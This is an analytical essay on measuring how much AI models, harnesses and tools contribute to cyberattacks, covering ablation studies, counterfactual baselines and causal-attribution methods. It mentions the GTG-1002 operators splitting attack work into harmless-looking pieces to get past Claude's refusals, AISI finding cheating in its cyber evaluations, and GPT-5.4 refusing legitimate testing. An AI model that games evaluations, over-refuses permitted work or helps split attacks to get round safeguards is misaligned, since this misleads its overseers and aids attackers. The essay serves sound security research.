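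Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so the result is zero if any factor is zero. That makes sense for predicting whether an attack will succeed, because an attack fails if it lacks a necessary ingredient. Guru and colleagues wanted to know which accounts deserve attention, even when some information is missing or unclear. They imagine an inexperienced user experimenting with a coding agent who accidentally produces an exploit that can spread by itself. If this user gets made-up marks of 0 for intent, 9 for the model's contribution and 8 for potential impact, multiplying them gives 0 and an analyst would miss the case. Adding them gives 17, so the analyst would still see it. Adding would also help the analyst notice someone who has built working malware but has no known victim.

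Guru and colleagues accept that, as a result, the score does not predict whether an attack will succeed. It also does not estimate the harm that would have happened without AI, because the sum includes no baseline. An expert who could have done everything by hand may score as high as an amateur who could have done none of it. Technical sophistication raises the score, even though skill reduced the uplift in the imaginary example.

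Including sophistication in the score has little effect on the ranking, since removing it left the top six accounts in the same order. But Guru and colleagues also conclude that skill is a weak predictor of how much uplift an actor gets from AI. The correlation of 0.28 they cite is between sophistication and the rest of the score, so it doesn't show how well skill predicts uplift.

The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues say better detection may have contributed, but they also saw more attackers asking for help with work inside networks they had already entered. The accounts and the available models differed between the two halves. The rise is a reason for defenders to worry, but it does not measure how much additional harm AI caused.

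GTG-1002, the group behind the 2025 spying campaign, scored the maximum of 100. It used 30 techniques from the ATT&CK catalogue, against a median of 16, but several low-risk accounts used more than 30. Guru and colleagues attribute the group's score to the harness, which let Claude chain the steps of an attack together. Testing that explanation would require comparing the campaign with the same model and tools in a simpler harness, but the score is based on the campaign alone.

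### Mythos Preview and a surge in spending

A baseline is useful only if it differs from the actual case in the part under study and in nothing else that matters. If something else changes too, the comparison mixes the effects, which statisticians call confounding. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, contains a good example. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on two of the model's skills, finding flaws in software and writing exploits for them.

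The evidence on exploits is strong. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. The baseline is the model one would have expected by that date. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the same trend.

Some sceptics had found the two models nearly equal. Epoch AI explains that some tests used an early version of Mythos Preview, weaker than the one partner organisations received, and that other tests were too easy to show a difference between the models. An investigator who records "Mythos Preview" without the version could also end up comparing the wrong one.

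Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities found exceeded its 2025 baseline by 142% in April 2026 and 262% in May. But Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic shared Mythos Preview, came with up to $100 million in credits for running the model, and OpenAI had a programme of its own. With that much money, people would probably have found many more flaws using older models too. The right comparison would be with previous models given the same budget, but nobody ran it. Epoch AI therefore considers it unclear how much better Mythos Preview is at finding flaws for a fixed amount of spending. It sees clearer advantages in fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws are serious.

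AISLE, a security startup, claimed that even some small open-weight models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. AISLE gave the models the relevant code and hints about what to look for, which made the task much easier than searching a whole program. The result is most relevant to an attacker whose harness can narrow the search in the same way. If the models could also find the flaws unaided, Mythos Preview would provide little uplift over them.

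The sceptics' other favourite example is curl, a program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. Curl's lead developer, Stenberg (2026), reported in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that Mythos had found one confirmed flaw. Epoch AI adds that the flaw was of low severity and that Mythos also reported four false positives. Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos did better than the AI tools that had already examined the code, and Epoch AI inferred that those tools had left little to find.

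Later discoveries weaken that inference. *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the project had fixed 18 more flaws by late June. One was 25 years old, so it was in the code when Mythos examined it. AISLE found six of the 18. AISLE (2026) says Stenberg's post had set off a wave of research, so the amount of effort again changed along with the tools. A limited search, a limited model or a well-tested program could each explain why Mythos found only one flaw.

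How flaws are counted also matters. In November, Anthropic's scanning service reported 45 vulnerabilities in curl. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed 36 of the others as ordinary bugs. Counting reports instead of confirmed vulnerabilities would make the measured effect nine times as large.

### How to state a baseline

An investigator can state a baseline in six steps.

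1. Describe the actor, including skill, budget and deadline.
2. Name the part to remove and what takes its place, which may be nothing, an older version, another model or a person.
3. Keep everything else the same, including the harness, the spending and the victims' defences, and list whatever could not stay the same.
4. Use only alternatives that this actor could have had on the date of the attack, and record their versions.
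5. Choose an outcome, such as confirmed breaches or money lost, and give the difference in absolute numbers. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) explains why: a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.
6. Say where the estimate for the alternative comes from and how uncertain it is. If another reasonable baseline gives a different answer, report both.

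For the 2025 spying campaign, a statement of this kind might read: "Claude did the work of about ten people in a state-sponsored group using the same public tools without AI. This estimate comes from a member of Anthropic's staff and has no published range. We do not know how many of the intrusions such a group would have achieved in the same time."

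## Measuring a part's effect by removing it

Nobody can rerun a real campaign with one part missing, so most comparisons with an alternative rely on estimates. On a test network, researchers can remove the part and try again, an experiment called an ablation. With an AI agent, they might take away its password cracker, swap its model for an older one or simplify its harness, and then give it the same task.

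### The two-by-two design

Removing one part shows what it adds to the parts that remain. It might add more or less alongside different parts, so a researcher who wants to measure the effects of both the model and the tools has to vary both. The simplest design has four conditions, pairing a weak or strong model with plain or specialised tools. All four get the same tasks, number of attempts and budget.

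Keeping everything else the same takes care. *HEPTABench* (2026), a framework for testing agents on particle physics, separates six factors that such tests often mix up. One is the provider, the service through which the agent reaches the model. It is treated separately because two providers can advertise the same model but run it with different instructions or settings. To measure the effect of tools, the framework holds the task, model, provider and harness fixed.

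"Plain" also needs a definition. Researchers often describe an agent as having plain tools when it has only a command line, but the machine behind that command line may have dozens of security tools installed. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a study of automated penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses), sorts tools into general ones that run code and system commands, security tools such as scanners, and specialised tools for unusual needs.

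The amateur's results in the imaginary attack on 40 companies fill three of the four cells. For the fourth, suppose that the previous model without specialised tools would have breached four companies.

| | Plain tools | Specialised tools |
|---|---|---|
| Previous model | 4 | 5 |
| New model | 8 | 12 |

Starting from four breaches, the new model alone adds four and the tools alone add one. Together they add eight, which is three more than the sum of the separate effects. This difference is the interaction. If S is the number of breaches,

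interaction = S(new, specialised) − S(new, plain) − S(previous, specialised) + S(previous, plain),

or 12 − 8 − 5 + 4 = 3. Put another way, the tools are worth one breach to the previous model and four to the new one. How to divide the extra three between model and tools is a separate problem, which the next section takes up.

The first three numbers are not enough to tell whether the model and the tools reinforce each other, because the interaction also depends on the fourth. If the previous model with plain tools had breached only one company, the interaction would be zero. If it had breached none, the interaction would be −1, which would mean that the model and the tools partly replaced each other.

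An interaction is also harder to measure than a simple difference, because it combines four uncertain numbers instead of two. Estimating it equally precisely takes about twice as many runs in each condition. Still, the interaction is often the number that matters. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent design, that an agent's performance is a property of the model and harness together.

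### Incalmo and the value of a task layer

An early experiment of this kind found that the software around the model had a very large effect. In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) built 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines, including one modelled on the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax. An attacker usually had to pass through several machines to reach anything valuable. The models they tested are now old, so we can infer little from their scores about what agents can do today.

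In the plain condition, Claude Sonnet 4 typed commands into an ordinary command-line shell. In the specialised condition, the same model used a system called Incalmo, which let it choose among five high-level tasks, such as scanning a network or moving to another machine, that conventional software then carried out. Incalmo also kept a record of the network and could suggest routes through it. In each condition, the model had five attempts of up to 75 minutes per network and succeeded if any attempt reached a valuable machine or file.

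Sonnet 4 succeeded in 37 of the 40 networks with Incalmo and in three with the shell. All five attempts succeeded in 28 networks with Incalmo and in none with the shell.

The model had access to scanners even in the plain condition, because the attacking machine ran Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with common security tools. But it often used them badly, pursuing irrelevant ideas or getting commands wrong. The difference of 34 networks therefore mostly measures the effect of the layer between the model and the public tools, which is closer to a harness than to a tool. Some of the difference may also come from how well Incalmo fit the test. Anthropic, which took part in the research, noted that some of Incalmo's tooling was built with these scenarios in mind and that attacking real networks would require more.

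Singer and colleagues then removed parts of Incalmo, using only ten of the networks to save money. Without the high-level tasks, none of the ten models succeeded in any network, although they could still consult the network record and use 19 smaller predefined tasks, such as reading a file or using one particular exploit. This was worse than the result with the ordinary shell, which Sonnet 4 had used to succeed in two of the same ten networks. The change also confined the models to a short list of actions, which may explain part of the drop. When the models kept the high-level tasks but lost the network record and route suggestions, the drop was smaller, at between one and five networks.

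Another variant kept the five tasks but had Claude Sonnet 3.5 carry them out instead of the conventional software. When the model took over all five tasks, it failed in all three networks tested. When it took over only one, it could succeed in all three networks, depending on the task. The model could evidently plan the attack and do some of the detailed work, but not all of it.

Which model did the planning mattered much less. With Incalmo, ten different models succeeded in six to nine of the ten networks. The published results also contain most of a two-by-two, with GPT-4o as the weaker model:

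| | Ordinary shell | Incalmo |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2 of 10 | 6 to 9 of 10 |

The interaction is between −4 and −1, so Incalmo helped the weaker model slightly more. This is weak evidence that a better model can replace the task layer, because there were only ten networks and scores were close to the maximum. The effect of the layer itself is much clearer.

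The language model may have contributed a lot even though one model did about as well as another. Singer and colleagues also tested MITRE's Caldera, a conventional attack program with over 1,000 actions and no language model. It made little progress and frequently attacked the machine it was running on. But Caldera differs from Incalmo in other ways too, so this comparison doesn't isolate the model's effect. A proper test would let a simple rule-based planner choose among Incalmo's five tasks. The difference between its results and the full system's would be the effect of having a language model at all.

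### The same networks with a newer model

Anthropic later returned to these networks without the Incalmo toolkit. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* explains that models had improved, so the company gave them only a shell on Kali Linux. Anthropic also published a step-by-step comparison on the Equifax network, and this comparison fills three of the four cells.

| | Shell on Kali Linux | Incalmo |
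|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Searched its own machine, never found the targets and gave up | Copied data from all 48 databases |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Copied data from at least two databases; succeeded in 2 of 5 attempts | No result given |

The newer model, Sonnet 4.5, did not need the help that the older one had needed. Anthropic concluded that specialised harnesses become less necessary as models improve, and that is true on this network. But on five of the nine networks tested, Sonnet 4.5 made no meaningful progress without the Incalmo toolkit. If it could have taken those networks with Incalmo, the toolkit would still have been valuable, but for harder targets. Results for Sonnet 4.5 with Incalmo on those five networks would have settled the question, but they are missing.

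### Cochise and the minimal harness

Happe and Cito (2026), in *Cochise*, started with as little harness as they could. Their program has 630 lines of code, compared with about 4,900 in Incalmo's core. One part keeps a plan and hands out tasks. Another carries out each task by sending commands to a Kali Linux machine, then reports back and is discarded.

The target was Game of Active Directory, a public practice network of five Windows servers in three domains. A domain is a group of accounts and machines under common administration, and an attacker who controls a domain controls everything in it. The agent started with access to a machine inside the network. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash each took control of all three domains in three of five runs, and at least one domain in every run.

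Happe and Cito argue that, because Cochise is a minimal harness, the offensive capability comes from the models and not from Cochise. Their result supports this as far as the harness goes, since an elaborate task layer was clearly unnecessary here. Harness design still made some difference. In pilot runs with a still simpler harness made for programming tasks, the model completed the first steps of an attack on this network but not the later ones. Happe and Cito caution that this was one harness with one model.

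The argument doesn't apply to the tools. The Kali machine came with standard security software, and in one run that Happe and Cito show, the agent used a public tool to take over a server. They did not repeat the test on a machine without that software, where the models might have written replacements or failed.

The Incalmo and Cochise studies differ in too many ways to show that capability moved from the toolkit into the model within about a year. Incalmo's networks had separate segments, and its attacker usually had to break in from outside, whereas Cochise began inside a flat network with common Windows weaknesses. Incalmo counted reaching a single valuable item in any of five attempts as success, while Cochise required taking everything in one run. The studies also used different models. Nobody knows how Sonnet 4 would have done with Cochise, or how Opus 4.7 would do on the 40 networks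 with an ordinary shell, and either test would be more informative than comparing the existing results.

Incalmo shows that a model can fail when given public tools but succeed when other software operates them. Cochise, however, shows that a strong model sometimes needs very little such software. Anthropic's rerun is better evidence of change over time because it kept the networks the same.

### When the agent replaces what was removed

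An ablation depends on the removed part staying removed, but agents often find another way to do the same work. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports tests by AI safety institutes and other government bodies from several countries. In the cyber tests, led by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), two unnamed models solved security puzzles using several tools, including one that ran shell commands and one that ran Python programs. The testers removed one of these two tools at a time but left the shell and Python installed on the machine, and the instructions still listed both as available.

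The models mostly worked around the missing tool. Without the shell tool, they ran shell commands from inside Python programs, and without the Python tool, they started Python from the shell. Success rates fell somewhat, and removing the shell lowered one model's rate more than the other's. The number of tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) rose far more. On one set of puzzles, removing the Python tool multiplied one model's token use by 13 and the other's by 120.

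The exercise therefore measured the value of convenient access to Python, not of Python itself. Seah and colleagues suggest that future tests should uninstall the software completely. Their figures also show why a test should record the number of tokens used as well as success, since under a tight token limit the same removal might have looked like a loss of ability.

The opposite mistake is to credit a tool the agent never used. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) tested seven harnesses and five models on one software task and recorded which tools the agents called, which often differed from the tools on offer. The study was designed to compare ways of connecting tools, including MCP, but that comparison was inconclusive. The choice of harness had a larger and more stable effect.

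Some agents go beyond workarounds and build new tools. *OpenSage* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets an agent write tools, register them for later use and create helper agents. Across 300 tasks that involved reproducing known software flaws, the agent wrote 39 tools, including fuzzers for particular file formats. When Li and colleagues replaced the whole tooling system with a bare terminal, the agent performed substantially worse.

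That drop combines at least two effects, because OpenSage had both a ready-made toolkit for analysing programs and the ability to make new tools. Li and colleagues did not test the two separately. They explain that the agent builds new tools out of existing ones, and that switching off tool creation and management would have made the toolkit unusable in practice.

The two-by-two design assumes that a researcher can change the model without changing the tools. If the model writes its own tools, a stronger model will probably write better ones, so the "specialised tools" column no longer contains the same tools in both rows. A researcher could give the weak model the tools that the strong model wrote. Any improvement in the weak model's performance would then be the effect of the tools alone, although the strong model would still deserve credit for writing them.

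Written instructions can also overlap with tools. In *When Skills Don't Help*, Jacob Chacko, Islam and colleagues (2026) re-examined 180 runs in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted 15 hacking puzzles. Only the amount of written guidance changed between conditions, from bare descriptions of the tools to a large collection of attack templates and lessons from earlier runs. The success rate was 77.8% without these packages of guidance, called skills, and 86.7% with the full collection, a gain of 8.9 percentage points. A separate benchmark had found an average gain of 16.2 points in other fields.

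The paper's title is stronger than its data can support. The difference of 8.9 points is not statistically significant, and its 95% confidence interval, from −6.8 to +24.6 points, is compatible with no effect but also with one larger than the average in other fields. By a standard calculation, a study would need nearly 300 runs per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size, and this one had 45.

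Jacob Chacko and colleagues suggest that precise, immediate feedback from the tools provided much of the help that written guidance would otherwise have given. In the terms used above, this predicts a negative interaction between tools and skills. They acknowledge that the puzzles may instead have been too easy to leave much room for improvement. To distinguish the two explanations, they propose testing each amount of guidance with both good and poor tool feedback, on harder tasks.

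### Tests of models from 2026

*Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct test of recent models with and without specialised tools. The researchers gave six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, five web applications containing 118 known flaws. The models found 4 to 8% of the flaws with a shell and the ability to send web requests, and 10 to 19% with an automated browser and Burp Suite, a widely used program for testing websites.

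The tools roughly doubled the models' coverage, but the models still missed most of the flaws. Agents that followed a professional testing procedure, using the same external tools, found more than half of the flaws within individual categories. That figure isn't directly comparable with the others because it counts flaws by category instead of across all 118. Dahiya and colleagues also have a stake in the result because they work for SuperIntel, whose own specialised models were in the comparison, and they argue that the field needs such models.

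An agent with low coverage may still be dangerous, because an attacker may need only one flaw, whereas a security tester wants to find them all. Recent models do much better on tests that reward finding a single route through a network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a simulated corporate network that requires 32 steps to capture and would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

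The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations from Britain's AI safety agency* reports that a newer version of Mythos completed all of AISI's simulations. Claude Opus 5 completed the 32-step network in eight of ten attempts in July, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), as quoted in onyxdigital's *It was in the system card*. These comparisons between models show how quickly the models' contribution has grown, but they can't show whether specialised tools still add anything, because there was no second condition with such tools.

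Two studies by the research organisation RAND show how easily several changes can get mixed together. In the earlier study, people attempting hacking challenges struggled even with help from 2025 models, which gave no statistically significant uplift. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a second test of the same challenges, using Claude Code with Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agents solved every challenge in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total.

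This is good evidence that novices can now do more, but it is hard to interpret as an ablation because the models were newer, they ran in an agent harness, and the person no longer did most of the work. Running an older model in Claude Code and giving people a newer model as an assistant would help separate these effects.

### How such tests mislead

A ceiling effect occurs when scores are so close to the maximum that they can't show further improvement. If an agent succeeds in 95% of tasks with plain tools, even a perfect toolkit can add only five percentage points. Happe and Cito warn that their practice network now leaves little room to measure progress. A finer measure can sometimes show a difference that the success rate doesn't. The two models they tested had the same headline score, but Opus 4.7 compromised about 38 accounts an hour, while Gemini 3 Flash compromised about 16 at roughly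 a twelfth of the hourly cost.

Another way to avoid a ceiling is to restrict the agent, but this distorts the results in a different way. AISI limited some of its tests to 2.5 million tokens and a simple harness because success rates were otherwise too high to calculate the length of task a model could manage. It says these restrictions understate what the models can do. The scores are acceptable for ranking models, but an investigator should not treat them as estimates of what a well-funded attacker could achieve.

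Unequal budgets can confound an ablation, as they did the counts of flaws found with Mythos Preview. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models and found that each tenfold increase in computing effort raised performance by about the same amount, with no plateau. The older models in the joint exercise had stopped improving before one million tokens, so the size of the error from unequal budgets depends on the model. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) offers a sounder template. It tests six models with each of two kinds of feedback on five benchmarks, using one shared harness and five runs per task.

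Most test networks also have no defenders. Incalmo's had none, and AISI's had neither active defenders nor any penalty for setting off alarms. A clumsy scan that might end the attack on a defended network has no consequences on these, and a tool for avoiding detection gives no benefit. These tests therefore overstate how far an agent would get against a well-protected company, and they may also produce the wrong ranking of tools.

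A model that refuses a task can look unable to do it. Singer and colleagues could not test OpenAI's reasoning models or GPT-5 because the company's safeguards blocked the attacks. Dahiya and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 refused legitimate testing in two or three of every five runs and could not reliably complete the structured procedure. A harness that splits the work into harmless-looking pieces, as the GTG-1002 operators did with Claude, might raise the score only by producing fewer refusals. The researcher would then mistake getting around a safeguard for added skill. Reporting refusals separately from failed attempts would make this visible.

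An agent may also succeed by cheating. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If an agent finds the answer somewhere in the test environment, removing its scanner will appear to make no difference, because the agent didn't need the scanner to succeed. Researchers have to read the record of each run to catch this.

Finally, researchers cannot delete what a model has learned as they can delete a tool. On the Equifax network, Sonnet 4.5 recognised a well-known flaw from 2017 and wrote working attack code for it without looking anything up, which Anthropic describes as reproducing an existing exploit. Incalmo kept its exploits in a library that a researcher could delete, but Sonnet 4.5 had learned this one in training. An ablation would count the attack code as part of the tools if it came from Incalmo's library and as part of the model if Sonnet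 4.5 wrote it, even though both versions derive from the same public work. Measuring that work's contribution to the model would require training another model without it.

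## Testing causes and dividing a joint effect

An ablation measures how much a part adds to an agent's success rate. After a particular attack, an investigator also has to decide whether the part was a cause of the harm and, if several parts caused it together, how much of the harm to assign to each. Redundancy makes both decisions harder because a part can contribute to an attack that would have succeeded without it.

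Suppose an attacker's harness uses two models, A and B, from different developers to break into a company's server. Either model can write working attack code, and a public tool delivers the code. In the parallel case, both models write code, the tool delivers both versions at the same time, and either version alone would have been enough. In the standby case, the harness calls B only if A fails. A succeeds, so B never runs.

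Four tests classify the models as follows.

| Test | A, parallel | B, parallel | A, standby | B, standby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| But-for | Not a cause | Not a cause | Not a cause | Not a cause |
| NESS | Cause | Cause | Cause | Disputed |
| Halpern-Pearl (2015 version) | Part of a cause | Part of a cause | Cause | Not a cause |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

The tool is a cause under every test, because no code could have reached the server without it.

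### But-for and NESS

The but-for test fails in the parallel case because A's code and B's code would each have got in without the other. Taken literally, the test implies that the tool caused the break-in but neither model did.

An investigator can apply the test to both models together, since the break-in would not have happened without the pair. This works in the parallel case, but the pair also passes in the standby case, where B did nothing. Utrecht University's *Actual Causation & Responsibility* describes the same problem with two ships on their way to dump waste in a harbour. The first ship dumps its waste and the authorities turn the second away, yet the pair still passes the test.

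The NESS test, which the legal scholar Richard Wright developed from earlier work by Hart and Honoré, handles the parallel case better. NESS stands for "necessary element of a sufficient set". A condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that was enough to produce the harm, and the set would not have been enough without it. A's code, the tool and the unpatched server form such a set, and without A's code the other two would not have been enough. A is therefore a cause, and the same reasoning applies to B. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020) explains that Wright calls this weak necessity, because the condition need only be necessary for one sufficient set, even if others exist.

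The standby case is harder because B seems to be a cause even though it never ran. B's readiness, the harness's rule for calling it, the tool and the unpatched server also look like a sufficient set, since together they guarantee a break-in whether or not A succeeds, and the set would not be sufficient without B.

Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, uses a poisoning to make this objection. Pamela drinks tea that Claire has poisoned, but David shoots her dead before the poison can work. Wright answers that the poison would be a cause only if Pamela was alive when it took effect. Similarly, in the standby case, B's code would be a cause only if it actually ran. Halpern agrees that whether Pamela was alive matters but doubts that NESS explains why, because on the most obvious meaning of "sufficient", the other conditions were already sufficient without it. He also asks where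 the list of conditions should stop, since it might have to include that Pamela had no immunity and that nobody gave her an antidote.

An investigator with good logs can remedy this in practice by admitting only events that the logs show happened. This rule is sensible, but it isn't part of the test, so the investigator has to add it.

### The Halpern-Pearl definition

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl defined causes through variables and equations instead. The investigator lists the variables that matter and writes down how each depends on the others. For the parallel case, the main equation is

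break-in = tool AND (A OR B).

An event is then an actual cause of the harm if it meets three conditions:

1. The event and the harm both happened.
2. Changing the event would have prevented the harm, if necessary with some other variables held fixed.
3. No smaller part of the event meets condition 2.

Versions of the definition differ in what the investigator may hold fixed. The original version lets the investigator, within limits, hold variables at values they did not actually have. The investigator can therefore suppose that B wrote no code. The break-in then depends on A, so A is a cause. B is a cause by the same reasoning.

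*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) allows other factors to be held fixed only at their actual values. B did write code, so the investigator cannot suppose otherwise when testing A, and changing A alone does not prevent the break-in. The two models together are therefore the cause, and each is only part of it. This version has the advantage of distinguishing the parallel case from an attack that needed both models, in which each would be a cause by itself.

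The 2015 version handles the standby case well if the variables include whether each model's code ran. B's code did not run. If the investigator holds that fact fixed and removes A, the break-in does not happen, so A is a cause. B is not a cause, because the break-in does not depend on B whichever facts the investigator holds fixed. Applying the definition therefore requires records of which model and tool ran at each stage.

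The choice of variables can also change which model counts as a cause. Halpern shows this with a forest fire that either lightning or an arsonist's match would have started alone, an example with the same structure as the parallel case. If the investigator adds variables for whether A's code alone, B's code alone or both brought down the server, each model becomes a full cause. If the investigator adds only a variable for whether B's code alone brought it down, A becomes the sole cause and B is not even part of a cause.

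Halpern considers this a strength because it focuses the argument on which description of the events is best. But in a dispute between two developers, B's developer could propose the description that clears B. The safest course is to describe every party's part in equal detail and to choose the variables before working out who benefits from the choice.

The Halpern-Pearl definition and NESS usually identify the same causes. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) gives conditions under which the definition is equivalent to a version of NESS.

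### Degrees of responsibility

So far a part either is a cause or is not. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, add a scale. If k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the harm depended on a part, then

degree of responsibility = 1/(k + 1).

A part that is not a cause has a degree of responsibility of 0. When a candidate wins a vote by 11 to 0, five voters would have to switch before any single remaining vote could decide the result, so each voter's degree is 1/6. In a 6–5 win, each winning voter's degree is 1.

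In the parallel case, the investigator has to remove B before the break-in depends on A, so k = 1 and A's degree of responsibility, 1/(k + 1), is 1/2. The tool's degree is 1. *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans* (Alechina, Halpern and Logan, 2017) uses a different formula, 1/k, which suits the 2015 definition. There, k is the number of elements in the cause plus the number of variables held fixed, and A's degree is again 1/2.

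A's degree of responsibility is less certain in the standby case. Chockler and Halpern's treatment of a similar example implies that it is 1/2. Halpern explains in his 2014 paper that it rises to 1 if the investigator may imagine a situation where A is missing and B is ready, but B's code still doesn't run. That situation would contradict the harness's rule, so 1/2 seems more reasonable.

These degrees are not shares, because they need not add up to 1. They add up to 2 in the parallel case and 11/6 in the 11–0 vote. With ten interchangeable models, each model's degree would be 1/10 and the tool's would still be 1. A part can therefore have a low degree because it had many substitutes, even if it did as much work as any other part.

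Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which is the expected degree of responsibility given what someone knew, or should have known, before acting. If ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and nobody knows which one of the rifles has live bullets, the marksman with that rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. The definition leaves out intentions and the alternatives open to each person, so it does not determine moral blame.

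### The probability of necessity

The tests above assume that the investigator knows what would have happened without a part, but usually the best available evidence is a success rate. In the Incalmo experiment, for example, Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 3 of 40 networks (0.075) with an ordinary shell and 37 of 40 (0.925) with the task layer.

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define the probability of necessity as the probability that an outcome would not have happened without a part, given that the part was present and the outcome did happen. Under two assumptions, it equals the excess fraction:

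(rate with the part − rate without it) / rate with the part.

For the task layer, this is (0.925 − 0.075)/0.925, or about 0.92. If an agent with the layer has broken into one of these networks, there is about a 92% chance that the same model would have failed with the shell.

One assumption is monotonicity, which here means that the layer never turns a success into a failure. If so, the three networks on which the model succeeded with the shell are among the 37 on which it succeeded with the layer, and the layer was necessary for the other 34. But the layer confines the model to a few tasks, so it could conceivably prevent some successes. If the model succeeded with the shell on exactly the three networks where it failed with the layer, the layer was necessary for all 37 successes. Without monotonicity, the probability that the layer was necessary for a success is between 0.92 and 1.

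The other assumption is that nothing confounds the comparison. This holds in the experiment, where both conditions used the same networks, but it could easily fail in the field. Suppose attackers with a task layer succeed 60% of the time and attackers without one succeed 20% of the time. The excess fraction is 0.67. If the attackers with the layer are more skilled and would have succeeded 40% of the time without it, the correct figure for them is 0.33. That difference could decide a case that depends on whether the layer was more likely than not to have been necessary.

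Tian and Pearl's framework assumes that, for each attack, there is a definite answer to what would have happened without the part, even if nobody knows it. Watson and Beckers (2026) question this assumption in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, where they consider outcomes that are partly random, as an AI agent's often are. If no hidden factor affects the outcome, the result of a run without the part is independent of the original result, and the probability of necessity is the rate at which attacks fail without the part.

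For the task layer, the two approaches give nearly the same result, 0.925 instead of 0.92. They can differ much more when the success rates are closer. With rates of 0.6 and 0.4, the excess fraction is 0.33 and the failure rate without the part is 0.6. Real targets differ in hidden ways, such as whether an administrator reused a password, so an investigator can seldom justify either exact figure and should report a range.

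Like the but-for test, the probability of necessity can miss a contributing cause that had a substitute. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* describes a distinction from epidemiology between excess cases of a disease, which would not have occurred without an exposure, and etiologic cases, which the exposure helped to cause. In the parallel case, A's code helped to cause the break-in, but the break-in would have happened without it, so it was an etiologic case but not an excess one.

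### Dividing the effect with Shapley values

The task layer can't attack anything without something to choose the tasks, so we can assume that its success rate alone is 0. Removing the model from the full system then lowers the success rate by 0.925, and removing the layer lowers it by 0.85. These effects add up to 1.775, nearly twice the full system's success rate of 0.925. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* describes the same problem in epidemiology, where the fractions of a disease attributable to several exposures can sum to more than 100%.

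A Shapley value avoids this by averaging what a part adds over every order in which someone could assemble the system. Here there are only two orders:

| Order | Model adds | Layer adds |
|---|---|---|
| Model, then layer | 0.075 | 0.85 |
| Layer, then model | 0.925 | 0 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.425 |

The averages add up to exactly 0.925. For n parts, if v(S) is the result with only the parts in set S, the Shapley value of part i is

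φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. The fraction in front is the proportion of orders in which exactly the parts in S come before i.

With two parts, this means each gets its separate effect plus half of the interaction. For the imaginary amateur in the last section, the new model alone added four breaches, the specialised tools alone added one, and the interaction added three. The Shapley values are therefore 5.5 for the model and 2.5 for the tools.

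The Shapley value is the only rule that meets all four of these requirements: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable parts get equal shares, a part that never adds anything gets nothing, and each part's share of two outcomes combined is the sum of its shares of each. These are reasonable requirements for a division, but splitting the interaction equally is still a convention, because no measurement could show that half of it belonged to the layer.

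Someone who thinks the actual sequence matters could use only one order. Those who argue that everything new came from the model, because the tools were already public, are in effect using only the order that puts the tools first. In the example, that order would assign all 0.925 to the model, while the opposite order would assign 0.85 to the layer. *CausalLoss-Fin* (Sharma, 2026) cites a warning that versions of the Shapley value with a built-in causal order can give counter-intuitive results.

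The split also depends on the assumption that the layer has a success rate of zero without the model. If the rule-based planner suggested in the last section succeeded in 40% of the networks using the layer, the model's value would fall to 0.3 and the layer's would rise to 0.625. Nobody has published that test for Incalmo.

### Adding a second model

Suppose the attacker also has a second model, identical to the first. With the layer and at least one model, the success rate is still 0.925, and with one or both models but no layer, it is 0.075. Removing only one of the two models therefore doesn't change the success rate.

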